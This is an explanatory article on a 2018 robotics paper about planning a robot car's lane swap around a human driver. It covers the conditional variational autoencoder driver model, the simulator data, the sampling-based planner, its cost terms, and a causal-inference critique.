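# Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction, the 2018 study by Schmerling, Leung, Vollprecht and Pavone

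## The lane-swap problem, earlier driver models and the recorded data

Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a way for a robot car to act around a human driver who might respond in several quite different ways. They recorded pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator, then trained a neural network to predict how likely a driver is to respond to the other car in each of these ways. Each time the robot car chooses a manoeuvre, it simulates nearly 100,000 human responses and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest average penalty. When people drove against it in the simulator, the robot sometimes got in front and sometimes braked to let the human go first. The researchers present these drives as examples and give no success rate because they think good behaviour in such an encounter is nearly impossible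 to quantify.

Edward Schmerling, Karen Leung, Wolf Vollprecht and Marco Pavone wrote the paper. It appeared as a preprint in October 2017 and then at ICRA, the IEEE's robotics and automation conference, held in Brisbane on 21–25 May 2018. Leung was then a doctoral student at Stanford University and is now an assistant professor who directs the Control and Trustworthy Robotics Laboratory, according to the University of Washington's *Karen Leung* page.

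### Why an average prediction fails

In traffic weaving, two cars in neighbouring lanes must swap lanes within a short stretch of road, as at a highway entrance or exit. Either driver can speed up and cross in front of the other, or brake and cross behind. Even experienced drivers find this hard, because which car will go first is often undecided until one driver starts to give way.

Roboticists call such a situation multimodal, meaning that it has several distinct likely outcomes, or modes, with little in between. (Elsewhere in AI the word describes systems that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. That sense plays no part here.)

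A predictor that gives a single number does badly in a multimodal situation. Let *y* be the human driver's acceleration and *x* everything the robot knows so far. A network that learns to minimise the expected squared error of its guess *g*(*x*), E[(*y* − *g*(*x*))² | *x*], outputs the mean, *g*(*x*) = E[*y* | *x*]. As Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture density networks*, the average of several correct answers need not be correct. Imagine that 38% of drivers accelerate at 2 m/s² and the other 62% brake at 2 m/s². The mean is 0.38 × 2 − 0.62 × 2, or about −0.5 m/s², and none of these drivers does that. A car that slows this gently also stays roughly alongside its neighbour, where neither can change lanes. *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that Schmerling and Pavone co-wrote, makes the same point with two people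 walking towards each other. Each can step left or right, and in the "average" case they collide.

Planning around a single expected response can also be dangerous. Schmerling and colleagues cite Google's report on a February 2016 accident in Silicon Valley. One of its self-driving cars pulled out to get around some sandbags, on the prediction that a bus coming up alongside would yield, but the bus did not. According to *DMV*, CBS News' account of Google's filing with California's motor vehicle department, the car was traveling at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and no one was injured. The Google employee in the driver's seat had also expected the bus to yield and did not intervene.

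### Planning around a model of the driver

If a driver may do several things, the robot needs to weigh the possibilities before it acts. A model-based method has two separate parts, a model of how people respond and a procedure that uses the model to choose the robot's actions. A model-free method learns the robot's actions directly from experience, so whatever it learns about people stays implicit in its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. Its advantage is that the robot learns only what it needs for the task. Ivanovic and colleagues prefer the model-based approach partly because it lets an engineer see why the planner chose as it did. It also lets the engineer change the robot's priorities, such as making it more courteous, without retraining the model of the human.

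Schmerling and colleagues choose the robot's actions with receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control. Every 0.3 seconds, the robot observes what the human has done, plans the next 1.5 seconds and begins to carry out that plan. Frequent replanning lets the robot recover from a fair number of wrong predictions, but it has less room to do so near the end of the road. The quality of the plan still depends on the driver model, and roboticists had already built such models in several ways.

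### Earlier driver models

One popular approach treats a driver as someone who is trying to get the best score. The score, or reward, is a weighted sum of features of the situation:

*r*(*x*, *u*) = *θ*ᵀ*φ*(*x*, *u*)

Here *x* is the state of the two cars, *u* the driver's action, *φ* a list of features such as the distance to the lane edge or to the other car, and *θ* the weights. (A cost is a negative reward, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward.) Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded driving to find the weights that make the recorded actions look like good choices. In a common probabilistic version, an action's probability grows exponentially with its reward, *p*(*u*) ∝ exp(*r*(*x*, *u*)), which allows for people who do not always choose the best action.

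Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put a driver model of this kind inside a planner. Their starting point was that a robot car's actions change what people do, whether or not its designers allow for it. The planner therefore treats the human as best-responding to the robot. For any robot plan *u*_R, the predicted human plan is

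*u*_H*(*u*_R) = argmax over *u*_H of *R*_H(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H)

where *R*_H is the human's total reward over the planning period. The robot then looks for the *u*_R that maximises its own reward, given that response. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this as a leader–follower game with the robot as leader. Hand-coded features and weights learned in a driving simulator make up the human's side of it.

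The robot merged in front of people to make them slow down, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first, though nobody had programmed these signals. A user study suggested that real people responded as intended. In an extended version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) also found that the robot was more efficient than one that treats the human car as a moving obstacle.

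The Stanford authors' main objection, which Ivanovic and colleagues spell out, is to how the planner searches for the best plan. The learned reward may well allow for several human responses, but the planner follows gradients, starting from one guess and improving it step by step until no small change helps. If the human yields in the initial guess, the planner will tend to find the best plan for a yielding human, and it never compares this with the case where the human pushes on. The planner therefore assumes a single outcome even though the underlying distribution has more than one.

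They also object to the features. Designers usually choose a few interpretable features that depend only on the current state, so the model doesn't account for what happened earlier in the encounter. Neither fault is inherent to inverse reinforcement learning. Ivanovic and colleagues grant that rich enough features could in theory represent any distribution, but then the method loses much of its interpretability, and sampling from the result may be too slow for planning.

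In 2015, Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues assumed in *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction* that every car, including the robot, is at any moment following one policy from a short preset list: keep to the lane, change lanes left or right, and at intersections turn, go straight or yield. Their software searches a car's recent track for points where its policy seems to have changed, and computes how well each policy explains the latest stretch. It then samples likely combinations of policies for the nearby cars, simulates each combination forward with the cars reacting to each other, and selects the robot policy with the highest expected reward. This is also receding-horizon planning, and it does account for several distinct intentions.

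The method is also fast. The slowest single simulation in Galceran and colleagues' highway test took 106 milliseconds, so a laptop could meet their target of one decision per second. They tested the prediction step on only 67 recorded trajectories, and after half of a trajectory it identified the right policy more than 85% of the time. However, an engineer has to think of the behaviours beforehand and tune them by hand. Galceran and colleagues' list has one policy for a lane change to the left, but weaving calls for at least two: cutting in ahead and dropping in behind. An engineer could add these, but Schmerling and colleagues wanted to avoid designing the human's behaviour for each scenario. Their framework makes no assumptions about what motivates drivers, and they tailored only the robot's cost function to weaving.

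### What the assumptions buy

A model that builds in assumptions about people can need much less data. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) measured this difference in a simulated merge in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. They cite the work of Schmerling and colleagues as their example of a model that learns human responses as a black box. In their test, the robot has trucks ahead of it and does best by moving left, in front of a human driver who will slow down to make room. The reward-based model, which has the built-in assumptions, learned this with about a tenth of the data that the black-box model needed. A model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data than either and still did much worse.

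With the black-box model, the robot merged in front only when the training data included drives by a robot that already behaved optimally. With ordinary data, the model had no examples of a person reacting to a car that cut in, and no built-in assumption that people avoid collisions, so the robot always waited and went behind.

There are good reasons not to treat this result as refuting the 2018 paper. The simulated human in the main test maximised a reward of exactly the form that the reward-based model assumed. Swamy and colleagues then altered the human in eight ways, including blind spots, panic and aggression. The reward-based model still performed well, but partly by luck, because some of its wrong predictions happened to offset the planner's short horizon. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to outperform it in general, given enough data of the right kind. Their black-box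 network also output a single predicted plan, so they did not test a model that gives probabilities for several responses.

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) compared rule-based and data-driven models of people in highway driving and in handing over objects. They note that rule-based models take little compute to run but often miss the diversity of real behaviour. However, the models that resembled human data more closely did not consistently produce better robots. These robots learned by trial and error against simulated people and did not plan with a driver model, so the finding applies only loosely to the 2018 study. It is still a reason to judge a driver model by what the robot does with it as well as by its predictions.

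Taken together, the 2018 design has to meet five demands:

1. The model gives probabilities for several distinct human responses, where a simpler one would give a single trajectory.
2. It takes in the history of the encounter, which carries hints about a driver's experience, mood or attention.
3. It takes in the robot's candidate future actions, so that the planner can compare how the human would probably respond to each.
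4. It learns from raw recordings, with no theory of what drivers want.
5. It produces samples fast enough for a robot that decides again every 0.3 seconds.

Schmerling and colleagues chose a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a neural network that uses a hidden variable to learn a distribution over outputs for a given input. The model makes few assumptions, so it needs many examples.

### The recorded trials

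Existing collections of real traffic data did not contain enough weaving encounters, so Schmerling and colleagues recorded 1,105 trials in a driving simulator with 19 pairs of people. The two drivers had to swap lanes within 135 metres of straight road and could not talk to each other. To discourage them from driving as if in a video game, the simulator displayed a speedometer, played an engine hum that varied with the car's speed and sounded a high-pitched alert above 38 m/s (85 mph).

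One car started at 29 m/s (65 mph), and the other at the same speed or 2 m/s faster or slower. At 29 m/s, a car covers 135 metres in a little under five seconds. If the speeds differed, the faster car started behind, at a distance that would bring the two level after 1, 2 or 3 seconds (the study's "crossover time") if neither driver touched the pedals. The gap was therefore only 2, 4 or 6 metres, so in many trials the cars already overlapped lengthwise at the start. If the speeds were equal, the cars started level.

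A few seconds of driving yield many training examples. A trial lasts about 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The model predicts 15 steps ahead, so about 35 moments in each trial have a full 1.5 seconds of future to learn from. Each trial also has two drivers, and either can play the human whose actions the model must predict:

1,105 trials × 2 drivers × 35 moments ≈ 77,000 examples

The figure of 77,000 somewhat overstates the variety in the data, because neighbouring examples from the same trial are almost identical and all of them come from at most 38 people. But both drivers in every trial wanted to move into the other's lane, so the recordings contain many examples of people reacting to a car that is trying to get ahead of them. The black-box model in the merging test lacked examples of this kind.

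The authors chose the starting positions to make it unclear who should go first. The share of trials in which the car from the left lane passed in front shows how far they succeeded:

| Crossover time | Left car 2 m/s slower | Equal speeds | Left car 2 m/s faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7.2% | – | 85.7% |
| 2 seconds | 13.1% | – | 76.2% |
| 3 seconds | 23.6% | – | 66.7% |
| None (level start) | – | 38.2% | – |

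The faster car usually goes first, but less reliably as the crossover time grows. This may be because a later crossover leaves it with a smaller lead. If neither car changed speed, the faster car would be about 7 metres ahead by the end of the road with a crossover after 1 second, but only about 3 metres ahead with a crossover after 3 seconds. When the cars started level at equal speeds, the right-hand car went first in 61.8% of trials.

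A robot that knew only the starting conditions and always predicted the more likely outcome would be wrong in 7.2% of trials in the clearest case, in a third of them when the left car is faster and the crossover comes after 3 seconds, and in 38.2% when the cars start level. These percentages are somewhat uncertain. If the trials were spread evenly across the starting conditions, each figure for unequal speeds rests on about 120 trials, and a figure such as 23.6% could be off by seven or eight points. Still, no plausible error would make the prediction reliable where the outcomes split 38–62.

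The percentages also pool all 19 pairs, so they mix two kinds of uncertainty. Some drivers may nearly always push ahead and others nearly always yield, or the same driver may push ahead in one trial and yield in the next. To the extent that drivers differ by habit, the first second or two of an encounter should help the robot tell which kind of driver it has met.

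## How the network learned to predict driver responses

### The input and the output

For a prediction made at step *t*, where each step lasts 0.1 seconds, Schmerling and colleagues define the network's input as

*x* = (both cars' states and actions up to step *t*; the robot's candidate actions for steps *t* + 1 to *t* + 15)

and the output as

*y* = (the human's actions for steps *t* + 1 to *t* + 15)

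A car's state is its position and velocity, both along the road and across it. The human's action at each step is a pair of accelerations, one in each direction, so *y* consists of 30 numbers over 15 steps. For motion across the road, the robot's action uses the rate of change of acceleration instead of the acceleration itself. Schmerling and colleagues explain that this keeps the steering command continuous.

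The recordings contain no robot, so during training the network receives the other driver's actual actions over the next 1.5 seconds in place of the robot's candidate actions. When the robot is driving, the network instead receives a plan that the robot has not carried out. It therefore matters whether the network has learned how such a plan would affect the human driver's actions or only which actions tend to accompany it.

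Schmerling and colleagues predict accelerations rather than positions because, at highway speed, accelerations correspond closely to what a driver controls directly, the pedals and the steering wheel. The planner needs positions to check for collisions, so software adds up the accelerations to get velocities, and the velocities to get positions. Accelerations also show the driver's choice more clearly. At a steady 29 m/s, a car covers 43.5 metres in 1.5 seconds. A driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² covers about 45.8 metres, and one who brakes at 2 m/s² covers about 41.3. These positions differ by only about a tenth of the distance travelled, while the accelerations have opposite signs.

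Data from real traffic offer some support for predicting acceleration. *Intention-aware Long Horizon Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles using Dual LSTM Networks* (2019) tests predictions up to 5 seconds ahead on recordings from the I-80 freeway. For a car's position along the road, predicting acceleration seemed to work better than predicting velocity or position directly.

Ivanovic and colleagues add that a network that outputs positions can predict movements no car could make, such as moving sideways. Predicting actions avoids this only to the extent that the model of the car's motion is realistic. The 2018 study uses a simple model in which the accelerations along and across the road are independent. This model rules out sudden jumps in position but would in principle let a stationary car slide sideways, though this hardly matters for cars travelling at 65 mph.

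The method also assumes that the robot can observe every past state and action of both cars. A simulator provides these exactly, but on a real road the robot would have to estimate them from its sensors. Ivanovic and colleagues warn that some, such as the angle of another car's front wheels, are very hard to estimate.

### A hidden variable for broad behaviours

A conditional variational autoencoder splits the prediction in two with a latent variable *z*, which nobody observes and which takes one of a fixed number of values:

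*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *x*)

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability of each value of *z* in the present situation, or roughly the probability that the driver is about to brake, speed up or carry on. The other factor, *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), is the probability density of one exact series of accelerations if the driver behaves that way. The sum runs over all values of *z*.

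One neural network, the encoder, computes *p*(*z* | *x*), and another, the decoder, computes *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Both use long short-term memory (LSTM) cells. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The encoder can therefore process a history of any length. Schmerling and colleagues adapted this layout from networks that generate dialogue and sketches.

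The sum lets the model represent several distinct responses. For the imaginary drivers who either accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², one value of *z* can stand for accelerating, with probability 0.38, and another for braking, with probability 0.62. If the accelerations within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the combined density is roughly a hundred times lower at the mean of about −0.5 m/s² than at −2 m/s², so the model correctly predicts that responses near the average are very unlikely.

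*z* can consist of several independent elements, each with several categories. Two elements with five categories each would give 5² = 25 combinations. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, *z* took 25 values in the 2018 model. They recommend starting with more values than seem necessary, because training gives the unneeded ones very low probabilities. Only a few values have much probability at any one time. An analysis of Trajectron++, a later model from the same group, found direct evidence for only 2 to 12 of its 25 values, and removing the others did not reduce its performance.

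### How training works without labels for *z*

Training adjusts the networks' weights to maximize log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the recorded examples. The recordings have no labels for *z*, and for any one example most values of *z* give the driver's actions a low probability and add almost nothing to the sum. A third network helps find the values that add the most. It takes *x* and the recorded future *y* and outputs *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*), an estimate of which values of *z* are likely to have produced that future.

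Ivanovic and colleagues bring *q* into the formula by multiplying and dividing by it, which turns the sum into an average over values of *z* drawn from *q*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = E_q[ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *x*) / *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) ]

They then take the logarithm of both sides. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Rearranging the terms gives

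log *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ E_q[ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) ] − D_KL[ *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *x*) ]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and training maximises this in place of the left-hand side. Its first term is the expected log-likelihood. It is high when the decoder, given the values of *z* that *q* favours, assigns a high density to what the driver really did. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

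D_KL[ *q* ‖ *p* ] = Σ_z *q*(*z*) log( *q*(*z*) / *p*(*z*) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Subtracting it from the training objective pulls together *q*, which depends on the driver's future actions, and the encoder's *p*(*z* | *x*), which does not. The encoder thus learns to predict from the history and the robot's plan which value of *z* the driver's future actions will fit.

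A small example with invented numbers shows what *q* contributes. Suppose that the encoder gives accelerating a probability of 0.38 and braking 0.62, and that the recorded driver accelerated. The decoder assigns these actions a density of 0.8 under "accelerating" and 0.001 under "braking". The exact value is then

log(0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.001) ≈ −1.19

If *q* gives accelerating 99% and braking 1%, the expected log-likelihood is −0.29 and the divergence is 0.91. The bound is therefore −1.20, almost the exact value. If *q* instead matched the encoder's 38% and 62%, the divergence would be zero, but the bound would fall to −4.37 because most of the weight would be on braking, which explains the recording badly. Ivanovic and colleagues note that one can also compute the sum exactly when *z* has few possible values.

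After training, the encoder and decoder predict the human's actions. The third network is no longer used, because it takes the human's future actions as input and the robot does not know them.

Training by likelihood has a safety advantage over the main alternative in generative modelling at the time, the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces examples and a second classifies them as real or generated. Ivanovic and colleagues object that GANs are hard to train and often produce only the most common behaviour, a failure called mode collapse. A GAN that produces only braking can still pass the second network's test if the braking looks realistic. Maximum likelihood training scores the model on every recorded example, so a model that gives accelerating almost no probability receives a large penalty for each driver who accelerates. In the example above, the log-likelihood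 of the accelerating driver under "braking" is log 0.001, or about −6.9.

### Timing within a behaviour

Two drivers who both brake may start at different moments. Schmerling and colleagues give the example of one who brakes at the third time step and another at the fourth. An ordinary Gaussian mixture model, which adds up several bell curves, would probably need a separate curve for each driver, because each curve is centred on one average series of actions. If both drivers brake at 3 m/s², at the third step one has an acceleration of −3 m/s² and the other of zero. A single curve covering both would be centred on −1.5 m/s² at that step, which matches neither driver, so the averaging problem recurs on a smaller scale.

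The number of components would grow quickly. Braking can start at any of 15 steps. If the driver also releases the brake at a later step within the horizon, there are 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 combinations of start and release. Different braking strengths and steering movements would multiply that number again.

The decoder avoids this by producing the series one step at a time:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = ∏ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to 15

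Here *y*ᵢ is the human's action at the *i*-th future step, and ∏ means the product of the 15 factors. Each factor depends on the actions drawn for earlier steps. At each step, the decoder receives the human's previous action, the robot's action for that step, *z* and the encoder's summary of *x*. It outputs a small Gaussian mixture over the human's next pair of accelerations.

A single rule can then cover every time at which a driver might start braking. Suppose a driver who has not yet braked has a 20% probability of starting at each step. The chance of starting at the third step is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, and at the fourth it is 10.2%. Once the driver has started, the previous action indicates braking, so the decoder can give a high probability to more braking. The model therefore has two levels of multimodality, in which *z* represents the broad behaviour and the mixture at each step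 represents its timing.

This also lets a driver's behaviour change partway through the 1.5 seconds, whereas Galceran and colleagues assume that a driver follows a single policy between changes.

The decoder predicts the driver's actions one step at a time, so an early error affects every later step. In ordinary training, it would always receive the driver's true previous action. When it predicts, that action isn't available, so it receives its own last output instead. A slightly wrong acceleration can then produce an input unlike any in training, which can lead to a larger error.

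Schmerling and colleagues reduce this risk by feeding the decoder its own prediction 10% of the time during training and the true action the other 90%. Each series has 14 such inputs after the first step, so if each choice is independent, about 77% of the training series contain at least one prediction (1 − 0.9¹⁴). This trains the decoder to continue from its own mistakes, though much less than it needs for when every input is its own prediction.

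### Drawing one human future

This example, which again uses invented numbers and leaves out steering, shows how the parts work together. Both cars are travelling at 29 m/s, and the robot's candidate plan is to accelerate hard.

1. The encoder processes *x* and gives braking a probability of 0.7, steady driving 0.2 and accelerating 0.1. A random draw picks the value of *z* for braking.
2. For the first step, the decoder outputs a mixture with 80% of its weight near zero and 20% near −3 m/s². A random draw from this mixture gives 0.1 m/s², so the driver has not braked yet.
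3. This value goes back into the decoder together with the robot's action for the second step. The decoder outputs a new mixture, and the next draw gives −0.1 m/s². The third gives zero.
4. The fourth draw gives −3.1 m/s². The driver has begun to brake, so the following mixtures lie almost entirely near −3 m/s², and so do the draws from them.
5. After 15 steps, software adds up the accelerations. The driver has braked at about 3 m/s² for 1.2 seconds. The car is now travelling at 25.4 m/s and is about 2.2 metres behind where it would have been at a steady speed.

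This is one sample from *p*(*y* | *x*). In another sample with the same value of *z*, the driver might brake at the second step, while under a different value of *z* the driver might speed up to stay in front. A different robot plan changes *x*, which changes the probabilities at every stage.

### What each level adds

To show why they wanted both levels, Schmerling and colleagues compared the model with simpler versions. They plotted 50 sampled futures from each of three versions for the same moment in one encounter. They also scored the versions by negative log-likelihood, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), on a fixed set of validation trials. Lower scores are better, and they can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

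| Version | Latent *z* | Mixture at each step | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LSTM (not plotted) | No | No | Both levels of multimodality |
| LSTM with mixtures | No | Yes | Any grouping of the futures into behaviours |
| Mixture of basic LSTMs | Yes | No | Sudden changes, such as a foot coming off the throttle |
| Full model | Yes | Yes | – |

The basic LSTM scored −9.70. All three plotted versions predicted that the driver would eventually stop accelerating, but they differed in how.

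The model needed a mixture of bell curves at each time step to predict that a driver would quickly release the throttle. If a driver has an 80% chance of still accelerating at 4 m/s² at the next step and a 20% chance of having dropped to zero, the best-fitting single bell curve has a mean of 3.2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s². Most samples from that curve fall between or outside the two possible values, so the model would predict a noisy decline instead of an abrupt release.

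Adding *z* to the version with mixtures sorted the futures into groups by how soon the driver would stop accelerating, but improved the score only slightly. This is probably because the decoder can already produce distinct futures without *z*, since a random draw at an early step affects all the later ones. Ivanovic and colleagues describe *z* as the main source of multimodality, with the mixtures in a lesser role, but the small gain suggests that in this dataset the mixtures could produce much of the multimodality alone. Schmerling and colleagues did not report whether *z* improved the robot's driving. They concede that traffic weaving may not require such powerful tools. They chose them for more complex scenes, where a robot might also have to consider people's gestures or speech.

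They also argue that *z* helps people interpret the predictions. An engineer can colour the sampled futures by their value of *z* and see which groups have a high probability under the model. In the weaving examples, some values correspond to speeding up and others to slowing down. But people assign these labels after looking at the samples. Training rewards only a good fit to the recordings, and Ivanovic and colleagues write that a human meaning for each value is "by no means guaranteed". Two values may stand for almost the same behaviour. The decoder also receives *x*, so a value need not mean the same thing in every situation.

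Schmerling, Leung and colleagues released the recordings, the training code and trained models, so other researchers can examine the groups. The robot's planner calculates penalties from the sampled accelerations, so a value of *z* is equally useful to it whether or not engineers can match that value to a named behavior such as braking.

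## How the robot chose its actions and what the simulator trials showed

The driver model predicts how a person may respond to a given robot plan, so the robot still needs a way to find a good one.

### One planning cycle

Schmerling and colleagues divide the 1.5-second prediction horizon into five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each window, the robot chooses one of four accelerations along the road (4, 0, −3 or −6 m/s²) and one of two lanes to steer towards, giving eight possible actions. Software computes a smooth path to the middle of the chosen lane, but the robot follows only the first 0.3 seconds of it, so it can start towards the lane divider in one window and turn back in the next.

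The car keeps moving while the computer plans, so during the first window the robot carries out an action from the previous cycle. The other four windows are open, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 candidate action sequences. One cycle then runs as follows:

1. In a screening round, the network samples 16 human responses to each of the 4,096 sequences, or 65,536 in all.
2. The planner averages the cost of the 16 simulated encounters for each sequence and keeps the 32 sequences with the lowest averages.
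3. In a final round, the network samples 1,024 responses to each of these 32, or another 32,768.
4. The robot adopts the sequence with the lowest average in the final round. It carries out that sequence's action for the second window next, and this becomes the fixed first window of the following cycle.

Simulating the 98,304 futures takes about 0.25 seconds on one consumer graphics card, just inside the 0.3-second limit for each cycle. The robot responds to a change in the human's driving after 0.3 seconds if the change comes just before a cycle begins, and after nearly 0.6 seconds if it comes just afterwards. People are not much faster; in *MotionLM*, a Waymo paper on predicting traffic, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) cite a minimum of about 0.5 seconds for an unimpaired driver to release the accelerator when the vehicle ahead brakes.

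Unlike a gradient method, scoring every sequence does not depend on an initial guess. But the number of sequences grows so fast with the horizon that this only works over short horizons. A 3-second horizon would have nine open windows and 8⁹, or about 134 million, sequences. Only the robot is limited to eight actions, and the simulated human can still accelerate or steer by any amount.

### What counted as a good plan

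The robot looks for the sequence with the lowest expected cost

E[ Σ 0.9ⁱ *J*ᵢ ], for *i* = 1 to 15

where *J*ᵢ is the cost at the *i*-th step and the expectation is over the human's responses. The factor 0.9ⁱ discounts later steps, so a cost at the last step counts for only 23% as much as the same cost at the first. Each *J*ᵢ is the sum of four terms. In the table, Δ*s* and Δ*τ* are the robot's position minus the human's, along and across the road, and Δ*v* is the difference in their speeds along it. The robot's acceleration along the road is *a*, its distance from the middle of its target lane is *d*, and its position *s* runs from −135 metres at the start of the road to 0 at the end.

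| Term | Cost per step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1000 × (9.25 − √(Δ*s*² + Δ*τ*²)) if the cars are within 8 m lengthwise and 2 m sideways, otherwise 0 | Keeps the cars apart |
| Effort | *a*² | Discourages hard braking and acceleration |
| Lane change | 500 × min(1.5 + *s*/150, 1) × *d* | Draws the robot into its target lane |
| Separation | −100 × min(max(Δ*s* × Δ*v*, 0), 1) | Rewards moving apart lengthwise |

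The published formula for the lane-change term begins with a minus sign, which would reward the robot for staying away from its target lane. The paper's text describes a penalty that grows with distance from the lane, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, and the table omits it.

Suppose the cars are 4 metres apart lengthwise and 1.5 metres apart sideways. The distance between their centres is 4.27 metres, and the collision term is about 4,980 per step. Braking at 6 m/s² adds a penalty of 36 per step, or 540 over 15 steps. Before discounting, a 10% chance of one such near-collision step therefore adds about as much to the expected penalty as braking that hard for the whole 1.5 seconds.

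The lane-change term is also large. For a robot 3.5 metres from the middle of its target lane, it is 1,050 per step at the start of the road and 1,750 per step over the last 75 metres. One step at that distance near the end of the road therefore carries the same expected penalty as a 35% chance of the near-collision in the example. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, point out that a planner of this kind encourages safe plans but does not enforce safety, which is why they added a separate safety controller.

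The separation term discourages the robot from staying alongside the human. It rewards pulling ahead and dropping back equally. A robot that is 2 metres ahead and 0.5 m/s faster earns the full reward of 100 per step.

Schmerling and colleagues call their cost function "admittedly rather ad hoc". The robot plans less than a third of the encounter at a time, so the cost function has to include a rough guide to what is good in the longer run. They preferred this to planning further ahead because they doubt that anyone can trust predictions of an interaction far into the future.

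### How many human responses the search covers

Schmerling and colleagues write that simulating nearly 100,000 futures lets them "claim coverage of all possible interaction modes" within the planning horizon. This can be true only of modes that the network has learned. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the robot is "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data". For example, the recordings include no driver who intends to stay in the same lane.

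The planner can miss rare responses even when the network has learned them, because it spreads its samples over so many sequences. If a driver has a 2% chance of responding in some way, there is about a 72% chance (0.98¹⁶) that none of a sequence's 16 samples in the screening round will include that response. If the response leads to one near-collision step costing 4,980, it should add about 100 to the sequence's expected cost. In the screening round, it usually adds nothing to the average, and otherwise it adds at least 311 (4,980 / 16). Because the planner picks the sequences with the lowest averages, it tends to pick those whose samples happened to miss the danger.

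The final round partly fixes this. A response with a 2% probability appears about 20 times in its 1,024 samples, and the estimate of that response's cost is usually within about 20 of the correct value of 100. A response with a 0.1% probability still does not appear in any of the 1,024 samples 36% of the time.

However, the final round can't recover a good sequence that did badly in the screening round by chance. The 32 finalists may also be much alike, since each possible action for the next window begins 512 of the 4,096 sequences. If all the finalists begin with the same action and the final round reveals that it is dangerous, the robot has to wait until the next cycle to choose another.

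### The trials with human drivers

The researchers connected the planner to the driving simulator and had people drive against it. They describe one decision and two complete encounters.

Early in an encounter, the network predicted that the human would probably accelerate and pass in front if the robot braked, and slow down if the robot accelerated hard. The planner instead chose the best sequence, which was to wait and then accelerate. The authors explain that this gave the robot time to see what the human would do.

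This explanation slightly overstates what the planner does. The cost formula scores each action sequence as if the robot will carry it out to the end whatever the human does, so it ignores the robot's ability to react later. The robot waited because hard braking and hard acceleration both had a higher effort cost. Leung and colleagues later revised the planner to favour actions that reveal the human's intentions.

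In one of the complete encounters, the human did little at first. The robot accelerated and nudged towards the lane divider, and the human braked and changed lanes behind it near the end of the road. The other encounter began in much the same way, but the human kept accelerating, so the robot braked and let the human pass in front. The same cost function led the robot to go first with one driver and second with the other, as the design intended. It has no term for cooperation, so the robot gave way only because pressing on had come to have a higher cost under that function.

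Schmerling and colleagues do not report how many drives they ran, how often the robot completed the swap or collided, or how any other planner would have done. They argue that a smooth and courteous lane change is not necessarily the quickest or safest, so it isn't clear what to measure. That is a good reason not to rank planners by a single score, but collisions and completed swaps are easy to count. The recordings also provided a human baseline, the share of trials in which the car from each lane went first. The same figure for the robot would have shown whether it pushed ahead more often than human drivers did. Schmerling and colleagues released the code for the trials, so other researchers could collect these numbers if they had a licence for the commercial driving simulator.

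The authors write that in the encounter where the robot went first, its acceleration caused the human driver to brake. One drive cannot establish this, because the driver might have braked anyway. The same problem applies on a larger scale to the network's training data.

### Whether the robot's plan causes the response

In the training data, a second driver's real actions take the place of the robot's plan. The second driver was also watching the road, and may have accelerated because the first driver was beginning to yield. The network can then learn that yielding accompanies acceleration, and the planner will treat the yielding as an effect of accelerating.

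Imagine 100 encounters in which half of the drivers yield whatever the partner does. Partners accelerate after 90% of yields and after 10% of non-yields:

| | Partner accelerates | Partner holds back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Driver pushes on | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Of the 50 drivers whose partner accelerated, 45 yielded. A network trained on these encounters correctly predicts that 90% of drivers yield when the partner accelerates. But if a robot accelerates without waiting to see what the driver does, only 50% will yield. These probabilities are written *p*(yield | accelerate) = 0.9 and *p*(yield | do(accelerate)) = 0.5 in the notation of causal inference.

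The error can change the robot's decision. Suppose that accelerating puts the robot in its target lane for one step, which reduces its penalty by 1,750, but leads to a near-collision step with a penalty of 4,980 if the driver does not yield. If the robot predicts a 10% risk of this, the expected near-collision penalty is 498, so it accelerates. But if the true risk is 50%, the expected penalty is 2,490 and the robot should wait.

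The mathematical model at the start of the 2018 paper does not have this fault. In its equation (2), the human's next action depends on the history so far and on the robot's next action:

*U*_h(*t* + 1) ~ *P*(states and actions up to *t*; robot's action at *t* + 1)

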